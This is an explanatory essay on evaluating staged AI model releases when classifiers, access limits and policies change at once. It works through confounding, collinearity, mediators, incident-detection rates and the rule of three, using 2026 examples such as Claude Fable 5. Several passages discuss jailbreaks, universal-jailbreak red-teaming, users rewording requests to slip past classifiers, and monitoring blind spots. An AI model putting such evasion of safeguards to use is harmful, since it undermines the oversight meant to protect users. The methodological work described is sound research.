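# Evaluating a staged AI model release when several safeguards change at once

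## Staged releases and the questions an evaluation can ask

A staged release makes an artificial intelligence (AI) model available in steps instead of all at once. The developer may start with a smaller version of the model, a small group of users or a narrow set of permitted uses, and widen the release later. A stage is a period in which a given set of users has a given kind of access. Developers usually present staging as a precaution that lets them see what the first users do and fix what goes wrong before many more people get access. Whether the precaution works is a question about cause and effect, and it is difficult to answer because developers seldom change only one thing between stages.

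### From larger models to more users

OpenAI used the term "staged release" in 2019 for the way it published GPT-2, a model that writes text. It trained the model in four sizes and released the weights, the learned numbers that let anyone run a copy, in stages from the smallest in February to the largest nine months later. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explained in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that larger models tend to perform better, which made OpenAI worry about misuse, and that findings from the small models could guide what it did with the large ones. OpenAI could not undo any of these releases, because published weights can't be recalled.

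Four years later, Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, described the practice more generally as releasing a system in stages over a predetermined time and using the time between stages to watch for malicious actors and study possible harms. She ranked it second among six levels of access that run from fully closed to fully open. The ranking is slightly odd, since staging is more a way of moving between levels than a level itself. In one of her examples, Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on a hosted service and planned to publish the weights afterwards, but the weights leaked after 12 days.

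Many of the most capable models now run only on their developers' servers, and customers reach them through an app or a programming interface (API). Because the weights of these models aren't published, staging usually means opening access to a few users first, or releasing some functions first. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice for AI providers, gives examples of "staging the access": limiting a model to vetted users, widening access as monitoring results come in, and withholding the weights at first. The same list of safeguards includes filtering a model's inputs and outputs and training it to refuse certain requests, and a developer can combine all of these with staging.

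Releases in June 2026 illustrate both current meanings of "staged release." OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 Sol to roughly 20 customers before anyone else, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). Anthropic (2026) offered one new model in two configurations: Claude Fable 5, for general use, with blocks on high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, and Claude Mythos 5, for a restricted group, with some of those blocks lifted. Developers don't always make the decision to stage a release on their own. The US government had asked for OpenAI's limited launch, a first of its kind according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

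### The case for staging and the case against it

In the original argument for staged release, Solaiman and colleagues wrote that the nine months gave OpenAI time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew, gave other researchers a chance to reduce misuse, and gave the public time to become warier of what it reads. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) recommended that outside audits take place during a staged release, and that a neutral "staged release board" decide who gets early access. If the developer controls access instead, auditors may appear afraid of losing it over an unflattering finding.

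In April 2023, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman argued that developers will miss errors in their own predictions unless the technology has "early and frequent contact with reality" (quoted in Willison, 2023). He said they could release successive snapshots of one training run, each a little better than the last, instead of rare, large upgrades. He was arguing for many steps, starting early, whereas the GPT-2 argument was for delaying the final step.

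OpenAI gave a related reason in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). Benchmark thresholds cannot capture every way people may use a model or combine it with other tools, so the company strengthened the safeguards and released the model in phases. It wanted the preview to show whether the safeguards limited misuse and whether legitimate users could still get normal work done. A forum post, *Proposal: The Glasswing Standard*, goes further, proposing that releasing to partners first become normal practice. Its author credits Anthropic's earlier restricted release of a Mythos model with giving the public advance notice of a jump in hacking ability.

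Sceptics argue that if a new model adds little to what people can already do with models on the market, holding it back from most of them prevents little. Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford University, made a similar argument about a government order that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 in June 2026. The Los Angeles Times reported that he had reviewed an analysis of the research behind the order and found no risks beyond those of other public models. He was objecting to a shutdown rather than to staging, but the same reasoning applies to both because the benefit of a restriction depends on what is available elsewhere.

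Staging may also add little to other precautions. A developer that tests a model thoroughly before release, leaves a safety margin, filters requests and monitors accounts has already covered most of what a cautious first stage would reveal. Staging is worth more when those precautions are poor.

Staged releases also have drawbacks. OpenAI complained that government-approved access keeps its best tools from businesses and from the people who defend computer networks. TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors* reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not object to extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers". Solaiman had similarly argued that developers gain power by selecting the early users. Early users may also be unrepresentative of later ones. Even supporters of a release board conceded that a staged release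 may not reveal every use.

The sceptics' premise about small steps needs checking for each release, and it looks weak for the first Mythos-class models. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic at first considered no existing safeguards sufficient and limited the model to a handful of organisations, then released a public version less than three months later. In its launch announcement, Anthropic claimed that Fable 5 exceeded every model it had made generally available. These are a company's judgements about its own product, but even a sceptic would expect staging to matter for a step of that size.

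### What changes between stages

Moving to a new stage gives developers an occasion to revise everything. *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, a set of recommendations from the non-profit coalition Partnership on AI, tells developers with a phased rollout to return to the guidance as their release plans progress. Following this advice is sensible for safety but makes evaluation harder. Four things tend to change between stages.

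*Policy* covers the rules on what users may do with the model and the automated safeguards that enforce those rules. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Fable 5 launched with a covert limit on its use for AI research, and that Anthropic withdrew the policy a day later after researchers protested.

*Testing* covers attempts by the developer and outsiders to find weaknesses. The June order took Fable 5 offline for all users. Before the model came back, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, reviewed its safeguards, according to Tom's Hardware. Testing leads to repairs, but it also reveals more faults, so a model can look worse simply because more people have examined it.

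*Access* means who can use the model, how much they can use it and at what price. It can widen for reasons unrelated to safety. For example, Anthropic added Fable 5 to some of its subscription plans on 20 July 2026, and Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, attributed this to competition from GPT-5.6 Sol.

*User behaviour* changes in ways the developer doesn't control. After OpenAI announced GPT-2, its staff found people on public forums discussing how to misuse the model. Solaiman and colleagues attributed these discussions to the media attention after the announcement. The discussions had declined by the second release in May.

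These changes often arrive together. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier, a smaller automated system that reads requests or answers and blocks or reroutes those it judges risky. Search Engine Journal reported that it also came with new usage limits. Two months later, Anthropic released upgraded models, cut costs for some users, adjusted its safety interventions and introduced privacy safeguards for business customers on the same day, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Anyone comparing August with September would therefore be comparing two combinations of changes.

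### Outcomes, counterfactuals and confounding

An evaluation needs an outcome, the quantity used to judge the release. This might be the number of harmful completions (answers that give real help with something prohibited) per 100,000 sessions, or the share of harmless requests that a classifier blocks by mistake. The choice matters when access widens. Suppose the rate of harmful completions falls from 12 to 6 per 100,000 sessions while use grows from 1 million sessions to 10 million. The average session is safer, but the number of harmful completions rises from 120 to 600. An evaluator should decide beforehand whether to judge the release by harm per session or by total harm.

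The effect of a change is the difference between the outcome that occurred and the counterfactual, which is the outcome that would have occurred if the developer had not made the change. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, so every estimate relies on a stand-in for it, such as an earlier period, a different group of users or a copy of the system in a laboratory. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how closely the stand-in matches the counterfactual.

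An earlier period is the easiest comparison to find, but often a bad one. In an invented case, paying customers have access to a model in both of two stages. In the first stage, they obtain 20 harmful completions per 100,000 sessions. The developer then switches on a new classifier and tightens its usage policy, and the rate falls to 12. But some of the early users were only curious about what they could make the model do and would have lost interest anyway. If the rate would have dropped to 16 without the new measures, the measures caused a drop of only 4, not 8. This problem is called confounding, and it occurs when something else that changed at the same time also affected the outcome. In the real case of GPT-2, an observer who credited OpenAI's precautions for the quieter forums of May 2019 would have overlooked the fading news coverage.

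The surest protection against confounding is to assign the change randomly, so that users with it and users without it differ only by chance. Without random assignment, researchers can use a quasi-experiment, a study that relies on timing, cut-offs or comparison groups instead. If a billing system delay leads a developer to launch a model in one country two weeks before it launches in a similar country, the second country gives some idea of what would have happened in the first without the launch. The quality of that estimate depends on whether outcomes in the two countries would otherwise have changed in similar ways, which researchers have to argue for rather than assume.

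### Package, component and staging effects

People who ask whether a staged release "worked" may be asking any of three questions. These questions can have different answers, which can lead to different decisions.

The package effect is the joint effect of all the changes made at a stage. To find it, an evaluator compares the stage as it happened with the same weeks under the old settings. In the invented case, the figure is 12 instead of 16, a reduction of 4. The evaluator can use this result to help decide whether to keep the whole stage or go back to the previous one, without knowing which measure caused the reduction. If the stage also admitted new users, going back would remove their access, so the comparison should count total harm and total benefit as well as rates.

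A component effect is the effect of one change with the others held at a stated setting. Measuring it for the classifier means comparing the new stage with and without the classifier, under the same policy. Suppose the new policy alone would have brought the rate down to 13, and adding the classifier brings it to 12. The classifier then removes 1. This is the relevant figure for a developer deciding whether to keep, loosen or drop a particular safeguard. Safeguards also have drawbacks. For example, Anthropic warned that the classifier it added to Fable 5 in July might flag harmless requests during routine coding, as Search Engine Journal noted. The effect has to be reported with its setting, because under the old policy the same classifier might have caught more and removed 3, taking the rate from 16 to 13. The difference between 3 and 1 is an interaction, the amount by which the effect of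 one change depends on whether another is present.

The staging effect is the difference between releasing a model in stages and releasing it to everyone at once. The comparison covers the whole period from the first day anyone had access, and it includes the benefits people lost by waiting. It informs the decision whether to stage the next release. The imagined all-at-once release should have only the safeguards that were ready on the first day, not the finished ones the staged release had by the end. If early users exposed faults that the developer then repaired, those repairs are part of what staging achieved.

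Comparing the staged release with a launch to everyone after a delay of the same length would also help to show what staging contributes. A plain delay gives the developer the same weeks for testing and the public the same weeks to prepare, but no outside user has access to the model during that time. If the delayed launch turns out as well as the staged one, any benefit of staging came from the extra time, as the GPT-2 argument implies. If the staged launch turns out better, early users taught the developer something it could not have learned alone, which was Brockman's point.

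The package effect and the staging effect can differ. If a classifier works well but would have worked just as well had everyone received the model on the first day, the package effect is large and the staging effect may be nil. Or the new safeguards may achieve nothing, but staging may still help by giving vetted partners time to repair their software before attackers can use the model. A developer who sees harmful completions fall after the second stage, and concludes that the next release should be staged too, has at best measured a package effect and mistaken it for a staging effect. Even a sound estimate of the staging effect applies only to the release it came from. If the sceptics are right about what drives the effect, it will shrink when the next model is a smaller step or its other safeguards are better, and grow when the reverse holds.

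## Why timing alone cannot separate simultaneous changes

When harmful completions fall just after a new stage opens, the timing suggests that something in the stage caused the fall. But if the developer made two changes on that date, as Anthropic did when it brought back Fable 5, a before-and-after comparison can't show how much each contributed.

### Two changes and four possible outcomes

Let c stand for a new classifier and a for an access limit, such as a rule that only customers with a verified identity may use the model. Each equals 1 when the measure is in force and 0 when it is not. Y(c, a) is the number of harmful completions per 100,000 sessions for a given combination, so Y(1, 0) is the rate with the classifier and without the access limit. The notation comes from the potential-outcomes framework, which formalises the comparison between what happened and what would have happened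 under different conditions. Greenland (2005), in *Epidemiologic measures and policy formulation*, applied the framework to health policy and argued that analysts should follow several outcomes at once. A developer could also tabulate false positives this way, but harmful completions are enough to show the problem.

Here is an invented example with all four values filled in:

| | No access limit | Access limit |
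|---|---|---|
| **No classifier** | 40 | 16 |
| **Classifier** | 20 | 10 |

The developer introduces both measures on the same day and therefore observes only the rates of 40 and 10. If the rate would have stayed at 40 without the measures, the package effect is a reduction of 30. The next question is how much of that reduction came from the classifier.

The reduction credited to each safeguard depends on which one is counted first. If the classifier comes first, it lowers the rate by 20, from 40 to 20, and the access limit lowers it by another 10. If the access limit comes first, it lowers the rate by 24, from 40 to 16, and the classifier lowers it by only 6 more. Both calculations are correct, and both give a total reduction of 30.

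The gap between 20 and 6 is the interaction, which an evaluator can also calculate from all four values:

Y(0, 0) − Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 1) + Y(1, 1) = 40 − 20 − 16 + 10 = 14

Used alone, one measure would remove 20 and the other 24, which add up to 44. Together they remove 30, because the access limit shuts out some of the people whose requests the classifier would have blocked.

The size of an interaction also depends on whether the evaluator measures effects as differences or as proportions. The classifier alone halves the rate, and the access limit alone cuts it by 60%. If each measure had the same proportional effect whether or not the other was present, the two together would leave a rate of 40 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 8, compared with the actual 10. So 12 of the 14 points of interaction arise because the second percentage cut applies to an already reduced rate, and only 2 reflect further overlap.

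Averaging each safeguard's effect over all possible orders avoids having to choose one. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value and use it to divide a joint gain among the people who produced it. Here the classifier gets (20 + 6) / 2 = 13 and the access limit gets (10 + 24) / 2 = 17. But the calculation requires the table's values for each safeguard alone, 20 and 16, which the developer never observed.

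Even with all four values, the developer couldn't use the Shapley value to decide what to do. Switching off the classifier while keeping the access limit would raise the rate from 10 to 16, an increase of 6, although the classifier's Shapley value is 13. Lifting the access limit while keeping the classifier would raise the rate by 10, although the limit's Shapley value is 17. These averages don't match the effect of any decision about either safeguard, but they are useful for sharing out credit, for example between two teams.

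### What the two observed figures leave open

Very different accounts of the safeguards fit a fall from 40 to 10:

| What might be true | Y(1, 0) | Y(0, 1) | Classifier's share, counted first | Classifier's share, counted second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The measures overlap, as above | 20 | 16 | 20 | 6 |
| Only the classifier works | 10 | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| Only the access limit works | 40 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
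| Either measure is enough | 10 | 10 | 30 | 0 |
| Neither works without the other | 40 | 40 | 0 | 30 |

All of these are plausible. The last row, for instance, could describe a classifier that leads to account bans. If banned users can open a new account within minutes, the bans achieve nothing until the developer also checks identities.

If an evaluator assumes that neither measure ever increases harm, both missing values must lie between 10 and 40, but the classifier's share could still be anything from 0 to 30. Without that assumption, the range is wider, because blocked requests may teach some users which wording to avoid. If the access limit alone would have brought the rate down to 7, then the classifier raised it by 3.

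Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't narrow the range. Ten million sessions would estimate the 40 and the 10 more precisely than ten thousand, but none of those sessions would have one measure without the other. With more changes, more combinations go unobserved. Two measures have four combinations, three have eight and four have 16, but a single move from one stage to the next covers only two of them. Data on the others has to come from another source, such as a factorial test, in which a laboratory runs every combination, or a group of users who receive one change without the other.

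### The same problem in a regression

Evaluators often hope that a regression will do the separating. A regression fits an equation to the data, in this case:

rate on day t = b0 + b1 × C(t) + b2 × A(t) + error

The column C(t) is 0 on days without the classifier and 1 on days with it, and the column A(t) is defined the same way for the access limit. The coefficient b1 should give the effect of the classifier with the access limit held fixed, and b2 should give the effect of the access limit with the classifier held fixed.

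Suppose the record covers 200 days and both measures start after day 100. Each column is then 100 zeros followed by 100 ones. Because the columns are identical, the equation depends only on the sum of b1 and b2, which has to be −30. The pairs −30 and 0, −15 and −15, and −50 and +20 fit the data equally well. Adding a column for the interaction would not help, because the product of two identical columns of zeros and ones is the same column.

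Statisticians call this perfect collinearity. Many statistics programs drop one of the columns and print a result for the other. If the program drops the access limit, the output shows an effect of −30 for the classifier, perhaps with a narrow margin of error. A reader who misses the note about the dropped column would mistake the effect of the whole package for the effect of the classifier alone.

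If the dates differ slightly, the regression has a unique answer, but usually an imprecise one. The variance of an estimate measures how much it would change if the evaluator repeated the study with new data. When two columns have a correlation of r, including both multiplies the variance of each estimate by 1 / (1 − r²), the variance inflation factor. This factor is about 10 at a correlation of 0.95 and about 50 at 0.99. The margin of error grows with the square root of the factor, so a correlation of 0.95 widens a margin of ±4 to roughly ±13, which is too wide to distinguish an effect of 6 from zero.

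Start dates that are close but not identical cause a similar problem. Suppose the access limit starts five days after the classifier, so that the 200 days consist of 100 with neither measure, 5 with the classifier only and 95 with both. The correlation between the columns is 0.95. The regression essentially estimates the classifier's effect by comparing those 5 days with the 100 before them. A weekend, a delay in the logs or a burst of people trying out the new classifier could distort the result. Waiting longer hardly helps, because a record twice as long would still contain only 5 days with the classifier alone.

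The five days also provide only some of the answers, because they show what happens with the classifier but without the access limit. In the invented example, the developer learns that the classifier removed 20 on its own and that the access limit then removed a further 10. It does not learn the 16, which it needs to decide whether the classifier is still worth keeping now that the access limit is in place. If the developer had introduced the access limit first, it would have learned the 16 but not the 20.

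### When user behaviour is a cause and when it is a result

Users change their behaviour at the same time as the developer changes the safeguards. Whether the regression should also include user behaviour depends on the direction of cause and effect.

User behaviour can be a confounder. Suppose a method for getting around the model's refusals spreads on social media, misuse attempts rise sharply, and the developer responds by switching on a classifier just before the surge fades by itself. The surge affected both when the developer switched on the classifier and how many harmful completions there were, so the evaluation needs to adjust for it.

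At other times the change in behaviour is a result of the safeguard. Suppose users make 400 attempts at misuse per 100,000 sessions and 10% succeed, which gives 40 harmful completions. After the developer switches on the classifier, some of these users give up because their requests no longer work. Attempts fall to 250, of which 8% succeed, leaving 20 harmful completions, so the classifier has prevented 20. If attempts were held at 400, however, the new success rate would give 32 harmful completions, and the classifier would appear to have prevented only 8. The other 12 were prevented by discouraging people, which is part of the classifier's purpose. Statisticians call the number of attempts a mediator in this case, because the classifier works partly by changing it.

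Adjusting for a mediator can also make a safeguard look more effective than it is. Suppose users respond to the classifier by rewording their requests and trying again, so that attempts rise to 500 and 4% succeed. That again makes 20 harmful completions. If the evaluator held attempts at 400, the figure would be 16, and they would report a reduction of 24 instead of the actual 20, because the adjustment leaves out the extra attempts the classifier caused.

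Comparing weeks with equal numbers of attempts can also bias the result. If a working jailbreak (a prompt that gets past the safeguards) circulates in some weeks, it may raise both the number of attempts and the share that succeed, and the evaluator may have no record of which weeks were affected. Because the classifier deters attempts, a week with the classifier can match a week without it only if something else raised the number of attempts. Among the weeks she compares, those with the classifier will therefore more often be weeks with the jailbreak, and the classifier will look less effective than it is.

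A useful rule is to adjust for behaviour from before a change and leave out behaviour that the change may have affected. This rule is harder to apply when the change is announced in advance. If the developer gives two weeks' notice of a classifier, some users may rush to send their requests before it starts, and the classifier would then have affected behaviour in the last days before its start date.

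When two safeguards change at once, the same variable can be a mediator for one and a confounder for the other. An access limit works mainly by changing who uses the model, so the mix of users mediates its effect, and adjusting for that mix would remove most of the effect. The mix also confounds the effect of a classifier introduced at the same time, because the riskiest accounts left on the day the classifier was introduced. A single regression that includes the mix of users therefore can't give the full effect of both safeguards, however good the data are.

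### How often policies coincide

Public policy researchers have the same difficulty, because governments tend to pass related laws together. In *The Revolution Will Be Hard to Evaluate*, Matthay, Hagan and colleagues (2021) measured how common this is. They began with 55 studies of the health effects of social policies, all published in 2019 in ten leading journals, and looked for databases recording where and when those policies and related ones had been in force. They found 13 usable databases, covering 502 policies on subjects such as tobacco, firearms, family leave and pensions.

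For each policy, they calculated how well the other policies in the same database predicted where and when it applied. Their measure, R², is 0 if the other policies don't help and 1 if they predict it perfectly. For 65% of the policies, R² was above 0.90, so less than a tenth of the variation was left for studying that policy separately. In an ordinary linear regression, an R² of 0.90 multiplies the variance of the policy's estimated effect by 10.

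Matthay and colleagues then estimated the loss of precision more directly. They generated an artificial health outcome, ran a regression with all the policies in a database, and recorded the variance of the estimated effect of one policy. They then shuffled the policies at random across places and dates, so that they no longer tended to occur together, and ran the regression again. After repeating this 1,000 times for each policy, they found that the overlap had multiplied the variance by a median of 57, which makes the margin of error about seven and a half times as wide.

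The overlap was worst among US state laws on recreational cannabis, where the typical correlation between two rules was 0.65 and four policies coincided perfectly. Among national laws on the rights of sexual minorities, the typical correlation was only 0.04. Policies that governments treat as alternatives, such as tax credits and tax allowances for children, coincided less often than policies that complement each other. A developer's safeguards should therefore resemble the cannabis laws, since one company chooses them to work together and often introduces them on the day of a release.

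These figures could be too high for some studies, because the calculation treats every policy in a database as relevant to the outcome, and an evaluator who can rule some out has fewer to adjust for. But there are reasons to think the figures are too low in general. The researchers looked for overlap only within each database, although a government may reform taxes and firearms law in the same year. Their software also dropped some policies that others predicted perfectly or almost perfectly.

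### Simulations with two known effects

The true effect of a real policy is unknown, so it is hard to tell how wrong an analysis is. Griffin, Schuler and colleagues (2021) avoided this problem in *Methodological considerations for estimating policy effects in the context of co-occurring policies* by simulating policies whose effects they chose. They took the real opioid death rates in the 50 US states from 1999 to 2016, picked 5 or 30 states at random, and altered those states' death rates as if each had adopted two policies. In most versions at least one policy reduced deaths, by between 5% and 20%. They then tested whether standard regressions could recover the effect of one policy, using 5,000 simulated datasets for each set of conditions.

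When the regression left out the other policy and the two started within about a year of each other, the estimates were biased by 82% in an autoregressive model, which accounts for each state's death rate in the previous year. The bias was 90% in a two-way fixed effects model, which allows for lasting differences between states and for changes common to all of them. A bias of 82% would turn a true reduction of 10% into an apparent reduction of about 18%, with most of the excess coming from the omitted policy.

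A gap of three to four years between the policies shrank the bias to about −7% in the autoregressive model, but the two-way fixed effects model was still off by 45%. An interval that is long enough for one method may therefore be too short for another.

Including both policies nearly eliminated the bias in the autoregressive model, keeping it below 2% even when the policies' dates were close together. But the variance was notably larger when the policies were less than a year apart. Griffin and colleagues warned that such imprecise estimates can lead researchers to dismiss a policy that works.

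These results applied when the order of the two policies varied from state to state. When the policy under study always came first, the autoregressive model overestimated its effect by 11% to 23% and underestimated the other's by 6% to 24%, even though the regression included both. The team pointed out that the data then contain no example of the later policy without the earlier one. Staged releases usually have the same problem, because every user gets the changes in the same order.

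When the policies took three years to reach full strength, the variance for closely spaced policies was eight times what it was when effects were immediate. A similar problem would arise over a shorter period if users needed several weeks to discover and adapt to a classifier.

However, adding 5 or 10 states that had adopted only one of the policies reduced both the bias and the variance. Even a small group of users who receive only the classifier or only the access limit may therefore improve the estimates. RAND's *Concurrent Policies Simulation Tool* shows how the results change with the number of states, the order of the policies and the time between them.

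The simulations were in some ways an easy test. They added the two effects together with no interaction, and each policy had the same effect in every state. Some states always had neither policy and could serve as a comparison, and the gap between the two adoption dates varied across adopting states. A developer that switches on two safeguards for all its users at once has neither a comparison group nor any variation in dates. The safeguards may well interact too, though evidence from other fields is thin. In tobacco control, which has a long history of combining taxes with smoking bans, *Strengthening tobacco control research* described the evidence on how policies affect each other's results as very limited and mixed.

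### Ways around the overlap

A companion paper, *What to Do When Everything Happens at Once* (Matthay et al., 2021), identifies seven analytic solutions. Some try to isolate the effect of one policy, and others estimate the combined effect of several.

The group then found that only 17 of the 55 studies reported checking whether any other policy had changed at about the same time. Thirty-six used at least one of the helpful approaches, so at least 19 used one without reporting a check. Some researchers may have checked without mentioning it, but readers can't tell. Griffin and colleagues noted a similar gap in research on opioid policy, where 94 of the 145 studies in an earlier review did not control for any other policy.

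One of the three most common approaches was to adjust for the other policies in a regression. This works if the policies' dates and places differ enough, but fails completely if they are the same, because the policies then have identical columns in the regression.

Another common approach is to study people affected by one policy but not the others. Matthay and colleagues gave the example of a US tax credit for low-income workers, which states often change along with other benefits. The government pays most of the credit between February and April, while the other benefits aren't seasonal. Researchers could therefore compare the health of eligible and ineligible people in months with and without payments.

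A developer could use the same idea if its new classifier reads only requests about hacking. The access limit should reduce harmful completions in both hacking and biology, whereas the classifier should have little effect on biology. Suppose the harmful completions in the invented example all concern hacking, and that those in biology fall by 60% over the same period. If the access limit reduced both kinds by the same percentage, it alone would have cut those in hacking from 40 to 16, and the classifier would have removed another 6. The estimate depends on that assumption, which the release data can't test. People who want help with hacking may be better at evading an identity check than people who ask about biology.

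The third common approach replaces a yes-or-no record of a policy with a measure that overlaps less with the other policies. Many places may have unemployment benefits, for example, but the amounts differ, and researchers have used these differences to study effects on health. The equivalent for a classifier would be its strictness. If a developer blocks requests more readily in one product than in another, and the access limit is the same in both, the difference in strictness gives some information about the effect of the classifier alone. But developers presumably choose stricter settings where they expect more misuse, which reintroduces confounding.

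Bayesian methods, which *Strengthening tobacco control research* also mentions, combine the data with prior assumptions about how large each effect is likely to be. They can make estimates more stable when policies overlap heavily. But if two changes share exactly the same dates, the data determine only their total effect, and the split between them comes from the assumptions. A laboratory result might justify such an assumption. Without that kind of evidence, two evaluators with different expectations could split the same 30 points differently, and both splits would be consistent with the data.

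Researchers can also study the policies as a group instead of trying to separate them. *U.S. States’ COVID-19 physical distancing policies and working-age adult mental health outcomes* covered 12 restrictions that states had often imposed together. It examined them one at a time, then combined them into an index, with weights estimated from the data, to measure how they related as a group to mental health. For a staged release, this approach would estimate the combined effect of the safeguards but not the effect of each one.

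All of these methods try to make up for the way the changes were introduced. In *Evaluating the health effects of co-occurring social policies*, written for the research programme Evidence for Action, Matthay and a co-author called randomisation the best solution and recommended staggering policy changes at random where possible. A developer can do this more easily than a legislature because it controls which accounts receive which settings. But it would need a separate random schedule for each change, because if every account received the classifier and the access limit on the same randomly chosen day, the two columns would still be identical.

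## What counts of incidents and blocked requests measure

A developer can count the incidents it noticed and the requests its safeguards blocked. It doesn't know the total number of harmful completions, although the examples so far have assumed it does. Either of its counts can change while the amount of harm stays the same, and a new stage can change both counts for several reasons.

### Five factors behind a recorded incident

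A count of recorded incidents is the product of five factors:

recorded incidents = sessions × attempts per session × share of attempts that succeed × share of successes detected × share of detected successes that the rules count as violations

An attempt succeeds if it produces a harmful completion, by a definition that the evaluator keeps fixed. The last factor depends on the developer's own rules, which may change. Here is an invented example of a model that moves from a small group of users to a larger one:

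| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sessions** | 1 million | 10 million | × 10 |
| **Attempts per million sessions** | 100 | 100 | × 1 |
| **Share that succeed** | 20% | 5% | × 0.25 |
| **Share detected** | 20% | 60% | × 3 |
| **Share the rules count** | 100% | 100% | × 1 |
| **Recorded incidents** | 4 | 30 | × 7.5 |

Before the change, 20 of 100 attempts succeed over 1 million sessions, and the developer detects 4 of those 20. Afterwards, 50 of 1,000 attempts succeed over 10 million sessions, and the developer detects 30 of those 50. The number of recorded incidents is now 7.5 times as high, but the rate has fallen by 25%, from 4 per million sessions to 3. The rate of harmful completions, detected or not, has fallen by 75%, from 20 per million sessions to 5, although their number has risen from 20 to 50.

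The developer can calculate the recorded figures from its own files. To estimate the true figures, it has to divide the recorded ones by the share of successes it detected, so any error in that share makes the estimate wrong by the same factor. If it detected 30% of successes in the later period instead of 60%, then 100 attempts succeeded, and the true rate fell by half instead of by three quarters.

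A new stage brings changes in access, policy, testing and users, and each affects more than one factor. Wider access raises the number of sessions, and it changes the number of attempts per session if the new users have different intentions. Policy, which includes the automated safeguards, affects how many attempts succeed, how many the developer detects and which ones it counts. A strict safeguard may also discourage people from trying. Testing lowers the share of attempts that succeed when the developer fixes the faults testers find, and it raises the share detected when the developer learns from the testers' methods what to look for. Users make more or fewer attempts as their interest changes. They also change how many attempts succeed and how many the developer detects when they share jailbreaks or learn to disguise their requests.

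### Changes in detection

On the day it launched Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers, partly to catch attacks spread across many requests. If it then recorded more incidents on Fable 5 than on earlier models, one reason could be that it had more records to search.

Three months later, the company partly reversed this change. It announced in *Made with Fable 5.1* that eligible business customers could use the new model and Fable 5 without any data retention until a replacement system was ready. The replacement stores the data on the customer's own infrastructure, and by default the customer does any human review. Anthropic describes the system as state of the art at preventing misuse, which may be right. But until it is ready, a fall in recorded incidents among these customers could mean only that Anthropic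 sees less of what they do.

Catching misuse also helps a developer catch more of it later. In a study of cyber misuse, Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had found through automated safeguards and its own investigations, and had banned between March 2025 and March 2026. It then updated its classifiers and expanded its monitoring to cover the warning signs it had identified. The next year's count will therefore come from a wider search, and could rise even if the amount of misuse stays the same.

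Evaluators can't calculate the share of successful attempts that were detected from the incident log, because it omits the undetected ones. Reviewing a random sample of sessions would help in principle, but harmful completions are rare. At the example's rate of 20 per million sessions, a sample of 10,000 would contain an average of 0.2 harmful completions, so reviewers would usually find none.

### What zero incidents shows

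Developers may also find no incidents during an early stage, but that doesn't mean the risk is zero. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) made the same point to surgeons about new operations with no complications in a series of patients. It recommended a formula often called the rule of three. If an event hasn't occurred in n cases, and n is more than 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n.

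The formula follows from the chance of seeing nothing. If each session independently has a probability p of an incident, the chance of no incidents in n sessions is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of p at which this chance is only 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

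A developer with no incidents in 1 million sessions can rule out incident rates above roughly 3 per million, but not lower rates. If the next stage has 10 million sessions, it could therefore have about 30 incidents, even if the model, the safeguards and the mix of users all stay the same.

This calculation assumes that the developer would have noticed every incident. If it detects only a share d of them, the upper limit becomes 3/(n × d). With 20% detection and no recorded incidents in 1 million sessions, the true rate could still be as high as 15 per million, or about 150 harmful completions in the next 10 million sessions. If the developer cannot estimate d, a count of zero puts no useful limit on the rate.

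The sessions also have to be independent, which sessions from the same customer usually aren't. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026) reported that Project Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic gave selected partners early access to its Mythos models, had grown from about 50 organisations to roughly 200. If none of them misused the model, and misuse depends mostly on which organisation has access, then n is closer to 200 than to the number of sessions. The upper limit is then 1.5% of organisations, however heavily they used the model. This limit applies only to organisations like the ones Anthropic selected, so Anthropic can infer little from it about the public.

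Readers can't apply the rule if the developer leaves out n. In its launch announcement for Fable 5, Anthropic wrote that an outside partner had tried harmful single-message cyber requests and that the model had complied with none. Anthropic did not say how many requests the partner tried. The upper limit would be 5% with 60 requests and 0.1% with 3,000.

According to the announcement, outsiders paid to look for faults found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across a wide range of harmful requests, in more than 1,000 hours. If every hour were an independent attempt of equal quality, the upper limit on the discovery rate would be about one per 330 hours. But testers build on what they learned earlier, and some are better than others. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in what Anthropic called a brief testing window.

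### Blocked requests and the Fable 5 figures

A developer can count blocked requests more completely than incidents, because its classifier can log every decision. But the count includes mistaken blocks as well as correct ones, and it depends heavily on what users ask for.

At launch, Anthropic reported that Fable 5's safeguards were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. When that happened, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article published by DeepLearning.AI, the outside testing company Artificial Analysis recorded fallbacks on roughly 8% of the tasks in its main index, mostly on science questions. Vals AI, another outside testing company, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. These figures are consistent because a set of biology questions will trigger a biology safeguard far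 more often than a typical day's work will, and because the testers counted tasks or questions while Anthropic counted sessions.

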